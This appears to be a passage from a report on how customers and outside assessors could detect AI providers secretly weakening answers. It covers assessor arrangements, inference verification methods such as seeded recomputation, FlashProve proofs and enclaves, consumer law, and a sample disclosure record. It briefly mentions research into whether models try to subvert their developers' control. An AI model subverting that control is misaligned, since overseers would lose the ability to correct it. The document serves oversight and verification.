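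In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is hard to answer, because only Anthropic's promise secures the assessors' access. Staff numbers matter less here, because two or three people could review a random sample of 400 flagged accounts.

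The assessors don't appear to have that assignment. In the pledge that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described their role as checking safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and assessing alignment (whether models behave as intended). The pledge doesn't mention service quality or distillation defences. METR could perhaps argue that a secretly weakened answer breaks the commitment to openness in Claude's constitution, but this would be a generous reading of METR's role.

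OpenAI's four assessors have narrower assignments, which the company announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans another test of the company's monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing internal alignment tests. None of these assignments covers the quality of the answers customers get or the measures against distillation.

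The terms also limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and that Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) noted that the programme looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo has said OpenAI narrowed their four-month pilot, and other researchers warned the limits could leave Apollo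 unable to reach a definite finding.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo explaining that it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An assessor investigating hidden degradation could use the same terms to ask whether any undisclosed rule had altered paying customers' answers since a given date. The company would have to answer formally or let the assessor publicly report its refusal.

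### Recomputing the answer

An assessor who reads a provider's logs has to trust that they describe what the servers did. Checking the calculation itself avoids relying on the logs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents Token-DiFR, a method that repeats the calculation on a trusted copy of the model.

Random sampling would normally make the two answers differ, so the provider and the verifier use the same *seed*, a number from which a program generates a fixed series of random-looking numbers. In the kind of sampling they studied, the system adds some of this noise to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier does the same at each position in the finished answer and measures the gap between its own choice and the provider's:

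gap = (score + temperature × noise, for the verifier's token) − (score + temperature × noise, for the provider's token)

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the provider should return the second token. If it returned the first, the gap is 0.3. Rounding can cause small gaps like this when two totals are close, so the verifier averages the gap over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest servers.

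More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method detected a 4-bit copy of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect one subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits. These results come from three open models with at most 30 billion weights.

Recomputing adds little work because a model can often read a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can write one. Rechecking 1% of all answers would add about 0.2% to 0.3% to the provider's computing. Finding rare interference is harder. If a hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of 10 million requests, a 1% sample would contain about 30 affected requests. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Karvonen and colleagues used, the check would also produce about 1,000 false alarms. The verifier would need a much stricter threshold or would have to focus on accounts that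 had complained.

Only someone with the weights can do this, which for Claude or GPT means the provider or an assessor it trusts. Customers of open models can already check answers at temperature 0, which requires no seed, but a dishonest provider could use the genuine model at that setting and a cheaper one at all others.

In a related approach, the provider sends a *fingerprint*, a compressed record of the model's internal numbers, with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, needs 25% to 75% less data than an earlier system, TOPLOC, and detected 4-bit precision from two tokens. But a provider could write an answer with any model, run the text through the genuine one, and send a valid fingerprint. The genuine model would still have to process everything, so the provider would save no money, but one that wanted to hinder a competitor could do it anyway.

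### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof lets the customer check which weights produced an answer without seeing them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. It can then send a proof with any answer, showing that those weights produced it.

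Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, not on Claude. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once, plus about 19 MB for a 1,024-token request, and can check the proof in about 20 seconds. The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one high-end chip. An earlier system that Karvonen and colleagues describe took 2,646 seconds for a single token of a much smaller model.

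Producing a proof still takes about 72 times as much computing as producing the answer, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested, so no provider will prove every answer. Proving one in a thousand would add about 7% to the computing required, which might be acceptable if customers chose which answers to have proved only after receiving them. Otherwise, a provider could behave well only on the answers it knew it would have to prove. Anthropic also warns that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly.

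Trusted hardware relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of mathematics. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the model in an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the owner can't read or change. The chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded, using a key that nobody can extract. The auditor's private tests and the provider's private weights go into the enclave, and only the audit result comes out. Later, each answer a customer receives comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

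The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors and generated fewer than two tokens per second. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the same model on a graphics chip. Most of the extra cost came from the slow processors, since the enclave only doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

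| Method | What it proves | Cost | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing with a shared seed | The stated model, settings and input give this answer | One quick pass over each answer checked | Whoever holds the weights and runs the check |
| Fingerprints | The stated model processed this text | A little extra data, plus recomputing | That the model also wrote the text |
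| FlashProve | The committed weights produced this answer | About 72 times the computing, for each proof | That the software is correct and the input is the customer's own |
| Attestable Audits | An audited model in an approved enclave gave this answer | About 48 times in the prototype | The chip's manufacturer |

### Why the right weights aren't enough

Even perfect proof that the weights are genuine would not have detected at least one of the methods Anthropic listed for its hidden safeguard. If the provider adds an instruction to give only general advice, the genuine model will write a vague answer. Kind says verification must also cover the input, because a provider can change the system prompt. Many providers keep their system prompts secret, but they could publish a hash of each one so that customers could check that everyone got the same instructions.

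A steering vector leaves the weights file unchanged, so a hash of that file won't reveal it. Recomputing the answer without the vector would reveal it, given enough tokens. A FlashProve proof should also fail, because adding the vector isn't part of the calculation the provider committed to. But if the provider made a separate commitment to a weakened model and gave that commitment only to suspected accounts, the proofs those accounts received would be valid. The provider should therefore publish one commitment for each model name, where all customers can see it.

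Routing leaves a similar gap. A proof that Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer is valid even if the customer asked for Fable 5.2, so the customer's software has to compare the model named in the proof with the one requested.

A check that covers all of this must include the software around the model. Anthropic has described a design for its servers in which a key server decides which software environments to trust. The company is exploring versions in which outsiders check the code and run their own key servers. If those servers released the keys to the weights only to approved software, the provider couldn't secretly add a steering vector unless the approved code already allowed one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic to and from the servers, committing to the records, and rechecking a random sample in an isolated facility. This check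 would also cover the software around the model. Neither idea lets customers check their answers today.

Technical proof also can't show motive. It could establish that the insurer got a weaker model on 40% of its letters, but the proof would be the same whether the provider honestly mistook the insurer's requests for distillation or used detection as a pretext.

### Consumer law

The European Union's 2019 directive on digital content and services gives consumers some protection if a service gets worse. When a company supplies a digital service over time, the contract must allow and give a valid reason for any change beyond what is needed to keep the service working as agreed. The company must also tell consumers clearly about the change and charge them nothing extra for it. If the change harms their use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must tell them in advance, and they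 can usually cancel free of charge within 30 days.

The directive also requires the provider to prove that its service met the contract if a fault appears during a subscription. This helps customers who suspect hidden degradation, because the provider holds the records. But the directive protects only consumers, so the insurer would have to rely on its contract. It is also unclear whether weakening the answers given to one suspected account counts as changing the service, and a provider could reply that it was enforcing its terms.

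In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Commission considers a practice deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The name of the model they are paying for probably affects those decisions.

The Federal Trade Commission's case against AT&T is a fairly close precedent. In 2014 the FTC sued the company for slowing the connections of customers with "unlimited" data plans once they had used a certain amount, arguing that AT&T hadn't adequately disclosed this. AT&T agreed in 2019 to pay $60 million to settle. An AI provider that mentions a restriction only in a long technical document could face the same argument. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, but many state laws let them bring similar claims.

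Most laws written for advanced AI aren't meant to regulate the everyday quality of its answers. California's 2025 act on frontier models, for example, concerns catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

### A minimal disclosure record

A provider could disclose the essentials of an anti-distillation measure on one page without revealing its thresholds. The entries below are invented.

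| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure and reason | A smaller model answers accounts suspected of distillation |
| Possible triggers | Coordinated requests from linked accounts; attempts to extract reasoning |
| Where it applies | One named snapshot, in the API only |
| Effect on the customer | Success on a fixed benchmark falls from 60% to 52%; the price falls to the smaller model's rate |
| Notice | With every affected answer |
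| Reach last quarter | 2,100 accounts; 0.02% of requests |
| Errors | An outside assessor found 48 innocent accounts in a random sample of 400 flagged ones |
| Appeals | 310 received, 140 successful, typically decided in two days |
| Change history | Began March 1; triggers widened May 9 to include linked accounts |
| Next review | September 1, when the measure ends unless the provider renews it |

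Distillers would learn little more from the list of triggers than from the warning signs OpenAI has already described to Congress. Outsiders could use the price to check whether the provider profits from its mistakes, and the dates to check whether the measure came after the threat.

The error figure is the share of flagged accounts that are innocent, which is more informative to a flagged customer than a false-positive rate. In this example, about 250 of the 2,100 flagged accounts were probably innocent, and successful appeals had cleared only 140. The provider would have to find the other 110 or so itself.
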